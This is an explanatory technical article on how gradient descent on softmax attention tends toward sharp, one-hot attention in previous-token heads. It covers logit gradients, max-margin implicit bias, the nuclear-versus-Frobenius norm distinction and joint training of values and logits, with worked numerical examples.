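# Does gradient descent make previous-token attention heads sharp? Implicit bias toward one-hot softmax attention

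## Previous-token heads, softmax gradients and implicit bias

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another. Heads acquire their roles during training, not by design. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts), and researchers afterwards inspect what each head does. Some heads, called previous-token heads, put most of their attention on the token just before the current one at almost every position. They are a type of fixed-offset head, which attends mainly to the token a constant number of positions back.

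Several theoretical papers study gradient descent on softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into shares of attention. They predict that attention ends up on very few tokens, and some prove that it ends up on exactly one. Whether these theorems explain previous-token heads depends on details of both the heads and the theorems, starting with how a head computes its attention.

### How a head computes its attention

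The standard definition comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. At each position the network holds a vector. The head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the attention logit is their dot product, scaled down:

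zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key (64 in the original model). The softmax then turns the logits for one query into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵢᵣ)

The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. Queries and keys therefore determine how much each position's value contributes to the output.

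A language model predicts the next token, so a position must not attend to later ones. The causal mask prevents this by setting their logits to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly 0. Every other key has a finite logit and gets a weight above 0. The ratio of two weights is the exponential of the logit gap, the difference between their logits. A head therefore reaches one-hot attention (weight 1 on one key and 0 on the rest) only if the gaps between that key and the other unmasked keys grow to infinity.

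Here is what a previous-token pattern looks like for a sentence of five tokens. Each row holds the weights for one query.

| Query | The | cat | sat | on | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0 |
| it | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The large numbers lie one step below the diagonal, except in the first row, where the token has no predecessor and puts all its weight on itself. The numbers are invented, but their pattern follows a head that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found in the first layer of a small two-layer model (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). That head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. How much weight such heads put on other tokens in larger models is an empirical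 question, which a later section addresses.

Attending to the previous token requires information about order, which a dot product of word meanings doesn't provide. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding to each token's vector. The encoding depends only on the token's position and is made of sine and cosine waves. They chose these waves partly because, for any fixed k, the encoding at position p + k is a linear function of the encoding at position p. They hypothesised that this would make attention by relative position easy to learn.

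### What previous-token heads are for

The best-understood use of a previous-token head is to feed an induction head, a head in a later layer that continues repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Juno Marsh" once and, a page later, reaches "Juno" again. At the second "Juno", the induction head attends to the earlier "Marsh" and raises the probability that "Marsh" comes next. A key computed from "Marsh" alone would not match the query from "Juno", so the previous-token head first copies "Juno" into the vector at the position of "Marsh". The induction head then computes its key from that copy, and the key matches the query from the second "Juno". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers, where a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same arrangement,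 with a first layer that uses positional embeddings to attend one token back.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. Induction heads formed early, in the same short phase in which the models became much better at using their context. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence linking the two as causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the heads directly by setting the output of all induction heads to zero. In models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, prediction on a synthetic in-context task fell to chance. A model of 3 billion parameters performed much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of random other heads did little harm.

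There is a limit to the claim, however. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim, while tasks such as word-level translation relied on the concept-level heads. So previous-token heads matter most where exact wording does. (These experiments also knock out the induction heads themselves; the importance of the heads that feed them follows from the mechanism.)

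### The gradient on an attention logit

To explain why training would make such a pattern sharp, we start with the effect of one gradient step on one logit. For a single query, whose index we drop, let zₖ be the logit of key k, aₖ its weight, vₖ its value and o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ the head's output. Let u be the gradient of the loss L with respect to o, the direction in which a small change in the output raises the loss fastest. The token score gₖ = −u · vₖ measures how much attending to token k would help the prediction, given the current values and output weights. It is positive when vₖ points against u. The logit zₖ instead reflects how much the head already attends to the token.

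The derivation takes three steps.

1. The output is linear in the weights, so ∂L/∂aⱼ = u · vⱼ = −gⱼ.
2. The weights sum to 1, so raising one logit changes all of them. Its own weight changes at the rate aₖ(1 − aₖ), and every other weight aⱼ at the rate −aⱼaₖ.
3. The chain rule adds up these effects. With ḡ = Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ for the weighted average score, the push that gradient descent gives to logit k is

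−∂L/∂zₖ = aₖ (gₖ − ḡ)

The push equals the attention weight times the difference between the token's score and the weighted average score. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same identity for a head trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The paper uses the negative of the token score, so its formulas have the opposite signs, and it calls the difference from the average an "advantage".

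In an example with four keys, each has a weight of 0.25 and only the first is useful, with a token score of 1 while the others score 0. The average score is 0.25. With a step size of 1, gradient descent changes the useful key's logit by 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.1875 and each of the other three by 0.25 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.0625. These changes sum to zero, as they always do, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The step raises the useful key's weight from 0.25 to about 0.30.

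If the scores stay at 1, 0, 0, 0 while the gap widens, the push on the useful logit is a(1 − a), where a is that key's weight:

| Logit gap | Weight on the useful key | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.2494 |
| 3 | 0.870 | 0.1131 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.0073 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The push is therefore strongest near the middle and almost disappears as attention approaches one-hot. In this example it never reverses, so the gap keeps growing, but ever more slowly. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would leave the softmax in this flat region, with extremely small gradients, so they divided the dot products by √d.

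The factor aₖ also slows learning when the best key has little weight. Suppose the best key has a score of 1 but a weight of only 0.01, and a second key with a score of 0.8 has the remaining 0.99. The push on the best key is then about 0.002, so attention can stay on the second key for a long time before training shifts it to the best one.

Real models are more complicated. Token scores change during training because they depend on the values, which train at the same time, and on u, which usually shrinks as predictions improve. Gradient descent also updates the query and key matrices rather than individual logits. Every position in every training text shares these matrices, so an update that changes one logit shifts many others.

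### Implicit bias in logistic regression

The idea of implicit bias in the theorems about attention comes from a simpler model. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one solution among many that fit the data equally well. It depends on the algorithm as well as the model. When an objective has several global optima, each optimisation method can have its own bias (*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, 2018).

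Logistic regression is the classic case. Each example is a vector x with a label y of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w · x for a weight vector w. The loss for one example is log(1 + exp(−y w · x)). Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some w puts every example on its correct side. Scaling up this w always lowers the loss, which approaches 0 but doesn't reach it at any finite w, so under gradient descent the weights grow without bound. Minimizing the loss does not determine the direction of w, because the loss approaches 0 along every direction that separates the data.

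Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which one gradient descent takes. After t steps, with a small enough step size,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector for which y ŵ · x is at least 1 on every example, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The direction of ŵ is that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. The reason lies in the exponential tail of the loss. Late in training, an example's contribution to the gradient is close to exp(−y w · x), so the examples nearest the boundary outweigh all others, and w grows as a combination of those few.

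Their numerical illustration has four such nearest points: (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1, and their mirror images through the origin with label −1. Here ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), and the boundary lies √2 from each point. The vector (1, 0) also classifies these four points correctly, but with a margin of only 0.5. Scaling up either vector would send the loss on these points to 0. Gradient descent turns towards the direction of ŵ, although the loss function contains no term for the margin.

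The direction of w converges very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all data sets the distance from the limiting direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops about a thousandfold while the length of w only doubles. Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a convolutional image classifier, which their main theorem does not cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. They also found that Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, did not converge to the same separator as gradient descent on a simple data set. This makes it harder to apply these results directly to transformers, because Vaswani and colleagues trained the original transformer with Adam.

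In classification, the length of the weight vector w hardly matters, since multiplying w by 10 changes no predicted label. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) can therefore use the limiting direction alone to explain why the trained model does well on new data. In attention, multiplying all logits by 10 also multiplies the gaps between them by 10, which turns a mild preference for one key into nearly one-hot attention. A theorem about the direction of the attention weights therefore identifies the key the head selects in the limit, but how sharp the head is when training stops depends on how large the norm of the weights has become.

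### Location, sharpness and the loss

Describing a head as sharp can conflate three claims. The first is about location, or which key gets the most weight. The second is about sharpness, or how strongly the head favors that key, which the logit gap measures. A head with 0.4 on the previous token and 0.2 on each of three others has the same location as a head with 0.99 on the previous token, but is less sharp. The third is about whether the loss drives the sharpness because a wider gap improves the prediction, or whether the sharp solution is only one of several equally good ones.

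Two small examples show that sharper attention does not always lower the loss. In the four-key example with fixed scores, more weight on the useful key always lowers the loss, so no special preference of the algorithm is needed to explain the concentration. Now take two keys with fixed values 1 and 0, and a target output of 0.8 under squared error. The loss is lowest when the first key has weight 0.8, a logit gap of about 1.39, and a sharper head would increase it. At that weight the token scores are zero, so gradient descent stops changing the logits.

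The loss can also be the same for sharp and diffuse attention. If four keys all have the value 2 and the right output is 2, any attention weights give the right output. One-hot attention on a single key with value 2 also gives it, whatever the other values are. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, begin from this ambiguity and ask whether the task requires concentrated attention or whether optimisation and the softmax favour it. The sharpness itself is an implicit bias in the strict sense only in the second case. Logistic regression has both kinds of effect, since the growth of the weights lowers the loss and the choice of direction is the bias. A result labelled "implicit bias" may therefore have a one-hot limit simply because one-hot attention lowers the loss.

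It is not obvious in advance whether a previous-token head needs to be sharp. An induction head has to recognise the token that the previous-token head copied, and any weight on neighbouring tokens mixes their content into the copy. This could cause false matches, which a sharper head would reduce. But a weight of 0.8 may make the copy recognisable enough, and then raising it to 0.99 would reduce the loss only slightly.

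Four accounts of how training concentrates attention bear on these questions.

- **Margin maximisation.** Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, hold the values fixed and prove, under conditions on the data and the starting point, that the attention weights grow without bound and approach a max-margin direction that separates one selected token per input from the rest.
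- **Joint training of scores and values.** In the simplified model of Varre and colleagues, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) trains the logits and the values together and reaches one-hot attention even though spread-out solutions exist.
- **Scan and snap.** Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, analyse a one-layer transformer without positional encoding, in which attention narrows towards tokens distinctive of the next token and then almost stops changing before it reaches a single one.
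- **The demands of the data.** Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, show that the first layer's gradient is largest between tokens that depend on each other directly, which leads the head to the previous token when each token in the sequence depends only on the one before.

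## The view that training attention maximises a margin

Tarzanagh and colleagues extend the max-margin result for logistic regression to the softmax of an attention layer, which divides attention among an input's tokens. The parameters could grow in many directions that would select the same tokens, one per input, and training brings them toward the direction that separates those tokens from the rest by the widest margin.

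### A model with one trained vector

The model reads an input of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, and predicts one label Y, which is +1 or −1. Each token has a key kₜ = Wxₜ, where the matrix W stays fixed. A vector p takes the place of the query, so the attention logit of token t is kₜ · p. The softmax turns these logits into attention weights aₜ, and the sign of the output gives the prediction:

f(X) = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ)

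The vector v stands in for both the value matrix and the output weights. It is also fixed, so gradient descent trains only p. The training loss is the average of ℓ(Y f(X)) over n examples, where ℓ can be any smooth, strictly decreasing function, such as the logistic loss. In a real transformer, p could correspond to the classification token, a special token that some models add to the input and use to make a prediction about the whole input. Training p instead of W makes little difference here, because for one fixed query, gradient descent on W follows the same path as gradient descent on p if the starting points and step sizes match.

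In this model the token score is γₜ = Y (v · xₜ). The general token score from the previous section equals γₜ times |ℓ′|, the steepness of the loss at the current output. Since |ℓ′| is the same for every token in an input, the two scores rank the tokens identically. But γₜ stays fixed during training because v is fixed.

The optimal token of an input is the one with the highest score. Since Y f(X) = Σₜ aₜγₜ is a weighted average of the scores, it can approach the highest score but not exceed it, so the loss is lowest when the optimal token has all the attention.

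### The hard-margin problem

Pick one token s in each training input. The hard-margin problem, which the paper labels ATT-SVM, is to find the shortest p that puts the logit of every picked token at least 1 above the logits of its competitors:

minimise ‖p‖ subject to p · (kᵢₛ − kᵢₜ) ≥ 1 for every input i and every token t other than s

A support vector machine (SVM) finds the separator with the widest margin. A solution exists only if the data are separable. The solution's direction is the max-margin direction for the picked tokens, and the margin is 1 divided by the solution's length. If the picked tokens are the optimal ones, this direction is the globally optimal max-margin direction.

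The paper illustrates this with a single input of three tokens whose keys lie in a plane. The optimal token has the key (−0.1, 1), and the other two have (0, 0) and (1, 0). With p = (p₁, p₂), the constraints are

- −0.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, against the token at (0, 0)
- −1.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1, against the token at (1, 0)

The shortest vector that satisfies the first constraint points along (−0.1, 1) and has a dot product of exactly 1 with it, so p = (−0.1, 1)/1.01 ≈ (−0.099, 0.990). This p also satisfies the second constraint, whose left side is about 1.099, so p solves the whole problem. Only (0, 0) lies on the margin, so moving (1, 0) a little would not change the answer. Changing the scores would not change it either, as long as the same token keeps the highest score.

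When Tarzanagh and colleagues ran gradient descent on this example from several starting points, every path turned towards the direction of this solution. The solution is far from one-hot. Its logit gaps are only 1 and 1.1, so the optimal token gets 59% of the attention. Multiplying the solution by ten raises that share to 99.99%.

### Where the margin comes from

The gradient on p shows why training approaches this direction. Each logit is the dot product of a key with p, so the push on p is the sum of the keys, each multiplied by the push on its logit. Suppose that the competitors all have the same score and that the optimal token, token 1, scores higher by Δ. For one input, the formula for the push on a logit then gives

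push on p = |ℓ′| Δ a₁ Σⱼ aⱼ (k₁ − kⱼ)

where the sum runs over the competitors. Each competitor pushes p along the difference between the optimal key and its own key, in proportion to the attention it still has.

In the example, starting at p = 0 gives all three tokens equal weight, so the two difference vectors, (−0.1, 1) and (−1.1, 1), count equally. The first step follows their sum, (−1.2, 2), which points well to the left of the max-margin direction. As p grows, the score of the token at (1, 0) falls further below that of the token at (0, 0), and its share of the remaining attention shrinks exponentially. Each step then comes almost entirely from the token at (0, 0) and points along (−0.1, 1). The shift is slow. When p is ten times as long as the hard-margin solution, the token at (1, 0) still gets 37% as much attention as the one at (0, 0), and at fifty times the length it gets 0.7%.

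The exponential that singles out the nearest examples comes from the softmax here, rather than from the tail of the loss as in logistic regression. The output can't exceed the highest token score, so the loss's slope |ℓ′| approaches a positive constant as attention concentrates, while the competing tokens' attention weights keep shrinking exponentially. The result therefore holds even for the linear loss ℓ(u) = −u, which has no tail.

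The proof for the best p of a given length uses the same fact. Let m be the margin. At length R, the max-margin direction leaves at most T·exp(−mR) of the attention on the wrong tokens in any input. A vector of the same length whose smallest gap is a fraction ε narrower leaves at least exp(−(1−ε)mR)/T in some input. For large enough R, this is more than the max-margin direction leaves by any chosen factor, so the loss is higher. The direction (−1, 1) shows this in the three-token example. It separates the optimal token from (1, 0) more widely than the max-margin direction does, but from (0, 0) less widely.

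| Length of p | Attention on wrong tokens, max-margin direction | Attention on wrong tokens, direction (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The ratio grows from 2 to about 80, although by then both directions are one-hot for any practical purpose.

The choice of loss still affects the path of training. With several inputs, each input's influence on the attention weights is roughly proportional to |ℓ′(γ)|γ, where γ is the score of its optimal token. If two inputs have optimal scores of 1 and 4, the second has four times as much influence under the linear loss. Under the logistic loss the first has more, by 0.27 to 0.07, because the model already classifies the second confidently. Tarzanagh and colleagues observed both tendencies early in training. A max-margin limit does not always require a decreasing loss. *Gaussian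 Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves one under squared error, for a minimal model of a previous-token head feeding an induction head.

### What the theorems assume

The broadest theorem in the 2023 paper is about the regularisation path, not gradient descent. This path gives, for each bound R, the p with the lowest loss among those of length at most R. If each input has a single optimal token and these tokens are separable, the direction of this p approaches the globally optimal max-margin direction as R grows, whatever the other tokens' scores are. Gradient descent may not find this direction, since the loss is not convex in p and descent can lead to a solution that is only locally optimal.

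The result for gradient descent also assumes that all the non-optimal tokens in each input have the same score. Then, with small enough steps and from any starting point, the length of p goes to infinity. The hard-margin solution has a dot product of at least 1 with every difference k₁ − kⱼ, so by the formula for the push, its dot product with the push is positive in every input. The total push is therefore never zero at any finite p, and gradient descent cannot converge to a finite p.

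The length of p diverges for any number of training inputs, but the proof that its direction approaches the global max-margin direction covers only a single input. This restriction is necessary, because in a counterexample with two inputs of two tokens each, gradient descent reached the global direction from one starting point and a different max-margin direction from another, in which attention goes to a lower-scoring token. The factor a₁ in the push helps explain this. Once an input's optimal token has lost nearly all its attention, that input hardly affects p, and the other input determines p's direction.

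Global convergence with many inputs needs stronger conditions on the data. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, prove it for nearly orthogonal token vectors, again with equal scores for the non-optimal tokens. The parameters must start small but can point in any direction, and training must use normalised gradient descent, which divides each step by the size of the gradient. The proof also gives convergence rates, which help determine whether real training gets close to the limit.

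Without equal scores, attention can, in theory, settle on a token that is only locally optimal. A choice of one token per input defines a hard-margin problem, and some competing tokens lie exactly on the margin of its solution. The choice is locally optimal if each chosen token scores higher than these nearest competitors, even if a token farther away scores higher still.

The three keys from before illustrate this if their scores are changed to 1 for (−0.1, 1), 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0). Picking (1, 0) gives the constraints p₁ ≥ 1 and 1.1p₁ − p₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is p = (1, 0). Only (0, 0) lies on the margin, and it scores lower than the picked token, so the pick is locally optimal even though another token scores twice as high. If gradient descent starts at p = (40, 0), the logits are 40 for the picked token, 0 for the worst token and −4 for the best. The worst and best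 tokens both get almost no attention, but the worst gets about 55 times as much as the best. The gradient therefore comes mostly from the worst token, and descent moves p further along (1, 0).

Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Each locally optimal direction has a cone around it, and if gradient descent starts inside that cone with a long enough p, the length of p diverges and its direction converges to the locally optimal one. The theorem applies to a head that already attends mostly to one token. Training normally starts from small parameters and nearly even attention, and the theorem does not determine which cone, if any, the parameters will enter. A companion result shows that the regularisation path within a small cone around any other direction cannot converge to that direction, provided the token scores are distinct and the keys have no special arrangement.

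Simulations on random data fill part of the gap. They used four inputs of six tokens each, with 1,000 trials for token vectors of 2 to 500 dimensions. In two dimensions, many runs ended with a finite p and attention spread over several tokens, because there was little room to separate the right tokens in all four inputs at once. In higher dimensions, attention nearly always became one-hot to within 0.00001, and p almost always pointed in a locally optimal direction. The share of runs that reached the global direction also rose with the dimension.

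The same paper reports a looser test on a real network, a vision transformer trained from scratch for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. Attention from the classification token, averaged over 12 heads, began diffuse and later concentrated on a few image patches, while the norm of the last layer's query-key matrix grew. The theory predicts that sparsity and norm rise together, but many other accounts would too, and an average over 12 heads cannot show whether any single head selected just one patch.

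Keeping v fixed is perhaps the least realistic assumption in the model, and the paper relaxes it for the regularisation path under the logistic loss. When v is free, the optimal tokens are the ones that give v the widest margin between the two labels, and the result assumes that mixing in any other token narrows that margin. Then p approaches a max-margin direction that separates tokens, and v approaches one that separates labels. The vector p no longer has to keep the full margin in inputs that lie well clear of the boundary between the labels. For gradient descent, Vasudeva and colleagues prove joint convergence on a particular data set with Gaussian tokens.

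### One merged matrix, or separate queries and keys

A real head compares many queries with many keys. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to this case. The logit of a token x for a query vector z is now x · Wz, where W = KQᵀ combines the key matrix K and the query matrix Q. The hard-margin constraints still require the optimal token's logit to be at least 1 above every other token's. The meaning of "shortest" changes, because there are several ways to measure the size of a matrix.

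If training adjusts the merged matrix W directly, the relevant size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If it adjusts K and Q separately, as transformers do, the relevant size is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes). This is because the regularisation path for separate matrices bounds ‖K‖² + ‖Q‖², and the smallest possible value of half that sum, over all K and Q that produce a given W, is the nuclear norm of W. For example, if the matrices are single numbers and W = 9, half the sum is (9 + 9)/2 = 9 for the factors 3 × 3, but (1 + 81)/2 = 41 for 1 × 9.

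Minimising the two norms can give different solutions. Suppose two diagonal matrices meet the constraints, one with diagonal entries 1 and 1, the other with 1.5 and 0. The first has the smaller Frobenius norm (1.41 against 1.5), and the second has the smaller nuclear norm (1.5 against 2). Minimising the nuclear norm tends to give low-rank matrices, which compare queries and keys along only a few directions. A head trained in the usual way should therefore rely on fewer features to tell the selected token from the others.

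The paper proves both halves of this view for the regularisation path. For gradient descent, it proves convergence results only with the merged matrix and leaves the separate matrices as an open problem, though they followed the nuclear-norm solution in its simulations. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof for gradient flow on K and Q, using the exponential loss and assuming that the non-optimal tokens have equal scores. It also assumes that a suitably scaled W converges, and that K and Q are diagonal or start in a special alignment with the data.

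The optimiser also affects which norm is minimised. Mirror descent is a family of methods that generalises gradient descent by measuring distances between parameters differently, and *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (2024) shows that members of this family lead to hard-margin problems with other norms. Adam and gradient descent can lead to different solutions even in logistic regression, so it would be risky to assume that a transformer trained with Adam minimises either of the two norms above. The norm determines which matrix selects the tokens, but it matters less for the sharpness of a head. Every version has the same constraints, so if the parameters diverge along any of these solutions, attention goes to the same tokens and becomes one-hot.

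*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* also extends the results for gradient descent on W to more cases. The norm diverges if the non-optimal tokens have equal scores, as before, or if they all lie exactly on the margin, which happens more often as the dimension grows. The direction converges to the global solution if the first step from zero ranks the optimal tokens first and all later steps keep them ahead by a margin. In simulations with five inputs of five tokens, the share of runs that reached the global solution approached 100% as the dimension increased, and the researchers conjecture that enough dimensions generally remove the bad local directions. For almost all data sets with unstructured token vectors, separability holds if the dimension is at least the number of inputs and at least T − 1. Positional keys recur in every input, so they are far from unstructured, and fixed offsets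 need a separate analysis.

### When the embeddings train too

The results so far take the token vectors as given, but in a language model they are learned embeddings, one for each entry in the vocabulary. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) analyse a text classifier in which both the embeddings and p are trained, with v still fixed. Training starts with one large gradient step on the embeddings and p. This step moves the embedding of each word s by approximately (η/2)αₛv, where η is the step size and αₛ is the word's signed frequency, defined as its number of occurrences in positive texts minus its number in negative texts, all divided by the total number of tokens. In the second stage, the embeddings stay fixed and gradient flow trains p.

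In a data set of two reviews, "good film" (positive) and "bad film" (negative), the signed frequencies are 0.25 for "good", −0.25 for "bad" and 0 for "film". The first step moves "good" along v and "bad" against it, and leaves "film" roughly in place. "Good" and "bad" then have the highest token scores in their respective reviews. The optimal tokens follow from the labels and don't have to be specified separately.

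The main theorem assumes that in every text, as in these two, exactly one word occurs only with the text's label and the rest are neutral. With high probability, the length of p then goes to infinity. The theorem does not prove that the direction of p converges, but if it does, the limit selects every telling word and is the max-margin direction for the tokens it selects. A neutral word might still tie with the telling word for the highest logit, which would split the attention between them. Wu and colleagues rule out ties if the vocabulary has only one neutral word, as in the film example, or if the hard-margin solution for the telling words alone is clearly shorter than the solution for any other selection.

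Under these restrictions on the data, p doesn't have to start near a solution, whereas it does in the local theorem for fixed embeddings. But the theorem requires a very large embedding dimension. Even for two texts of two words, the stated bound exceeds 10⁴⁴. Experiments at ordinary sizes are more encouraging. When all parameters were trained to convergence on IMDB film reviews and Yelp customer reviews, words that occurred mostly with one label got higher attention logits than neutral words. This also held in a two-layer model.

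### Sharpness, direction and the choice of token

The loss alone favours one-hot attention in these models when one token scores strictly best, as in the earlier four-key example. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proves in a lemma that no finite W reaches the lowest possible loss, and that scaling up any W that separates the optimal tokens makes the loss approach it. Implicit bias in the strict sense therefore explains only the direction in which the parameters grow.

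Even the pressure towards one-hot attention depends on the assumption that the prediction is linear in the head's output. For example, suppose two tokens have orthogonal vectors of length 1 and scores of 1 and 0.8, and the output's score is reduced by half its squared length. The total is highest when the tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so a sharper head would do worse. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that penalties of this kind can make it best to select several tokens. They propose that W then has two parts, one that grows without bound and suppresses the unwanted tokens, and one that stays finite and sets the proportions among the selected ones. In simulations with a small nonlinear network after the attention layer, this description matched the trained W closely, although they left out runs in which it was unclear whether a token counted as selected. The output of a previous-token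 head passes through later nonlinear layers, so we can't reliably infer from the linear case how sharp such a head should be.

The theorems also do not explain why attention selects a particular token. They show where attention goes given a set of scores, and those scores come from v and the labels. In the classifier of Wu and colleagues, the scores come from word counts and the model has no information about order, so shuffling the words of every review would change neither the loss nor the trained parameters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not describe how a model learns the causal structure between tokens. The single-vector model is more flexible because its keys can be any vectors, so they might encode positions. It would then predict a sharp previous-token head if the previous token had the highest score in every example, and an equally sharp head at offset 2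 if the token two places back did.

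## The view that training scores and values together forces one-hot attention

The max-margin theorems mostly hold the values fixed, so one token in each input is better than the others from the start, and one-hot attention lowers the loss. Varre and colleagues remove this advantage with a model in which the values train together with the logits and any key could work. Attention still ends up on a single key. Theirs is the strongest claim among the four accounts that sharpness is a bias of training rather than a requirement of the task.

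### The value-softmax model

The model keeps only the last part of an attention head. It has p values, v₁ to vₚ, and p attention logits, z₁ to zₚ. The output is still o = Σₖ aₖvₖ, or V·softmax(z) in matrix form. The values and logits are free parameters, with no queries, keys or input text behind them. The main theorem uses the logistic loss

L = log(1 + exp(−b · o))

where b is a fixed target vector. The loss falls as the output moves further along b.

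Uniform and one-hot attention can give the same output in this model, as in the earlier example of four keys with equal values. Uniform attention can also drive the loss to 0, since all the values can grow along b. A one-hot limit here is therefore an implicit bias in the strict sense.

One-hot attention does allow a larger b · o than uniform attention for values of the same total size (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). The largest possible b · o is √p times as large, or 2.8 times with eight keys. The loss doesn't penalise size, but even without a penalty, gradient descent often favours solutions that get a larger margin from parameters of a given size, as it does in logistic regression.

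### How a small lead grows

Only the part of each value that points along b affects the loss. Let rₖ = b · vₖ be the projected value of key k, and let r̄ = Σⱼ aⱼrⱼ be the weighted average. The steepness of the loss is γ = 1/(1 + exp(r̄)). If b has length 1, gradient flow gives two coupled equations:

drₖ/dt = γ aₖ

dzₖ/dt = γ aₖ (rₖ − r̄)

The first equation holds because the output multiplies each value by its attention weight, so the value's gradient has the same factor. The second equation is the general formula for the push on a logit, with γrₖ as the token score. Varre and colleagues print both equations with a minus sign. This appears to be a misprint, because their derivation gives plus signs, and with minus signs the loss would rise.

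Suppose all the logits start at 0 and one key has a slightly higher projected value than the others. All the values grow at the same rate at first because the attention weights are equal. But the leading key's value is above average, so its logit rises and it gains attention. Its value then grows faster than the others and moves further above average, so its logit rises even faster.

Comparing two keys i and j shows why the lead can't reverse. The average r̄ cancels out, which leaves

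d(rᵢ − rⱼ)/dt = γ (aᵢ − aⱼ)

d(exp(−zⱼ) − exp(−zᵢ))/dt = γ (rᵢ − rⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The left side of the second equation is positive exactly when key i has the higher logit. A key that leads in value therefore comes to lead in attention, which widens its lead in value. Varre and colleagues use this to prove that the keys keep their initial order throughout training (order preservation) and that the gap between any two projected values keeps growing (repulsion).

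The pattern resembles the replicator equation in evolutionary biology, in which a type becomes more common if its fitness exceeds the population average. Here fitness also depends on how common the type already is.

### A slow approach to the limit

Under the logistic loss, the attention weight of the initially leading key tends to 1 and all the others tend to 0. The proof bounds the ratio between the weight of any other key j and that of the leader, key 1:

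aⱼ / a₁ ≤ 1 / (1 + δΓ/p)

Here δ is the smallest initial gap between projected values, and Γ is the accumulated gradient, the integral of γ over training time. Attention becomes one-hot because Γ grows without limit, though only like log t.

The guarantee is weak. With an initial gap of 0.1, eight keys and an accumulated gradient of 10, it ensures only that the runner-up's weight is below 0.89 times the leader's. Solving the two equations numerically for a leader that starts 0.1 ahead of seven tied keys shows how far this bound is from the actual path. The bound still applies with ties because its proof uses only the leader's lead. Times are approximate, and one unit of time corresponds to ten gradient steps of size 0.1.

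| Training time | Accumulated gradient | Leader's weight | Rival's weight as a fraction of the leader's | Guaranteed upper bound on that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 120 | 20.3 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 190 | 23.3 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 900 | 26.8 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 9,000 | 29.4 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.73 |

Early in training, attention has barely moved and the bound is close to the actual value. Later, the bound is far too pessimistic. The leader's weight rises from 0.28 to 0.89 between times 120 and 900, but a further tenfold increase in training time adds only 0.06.

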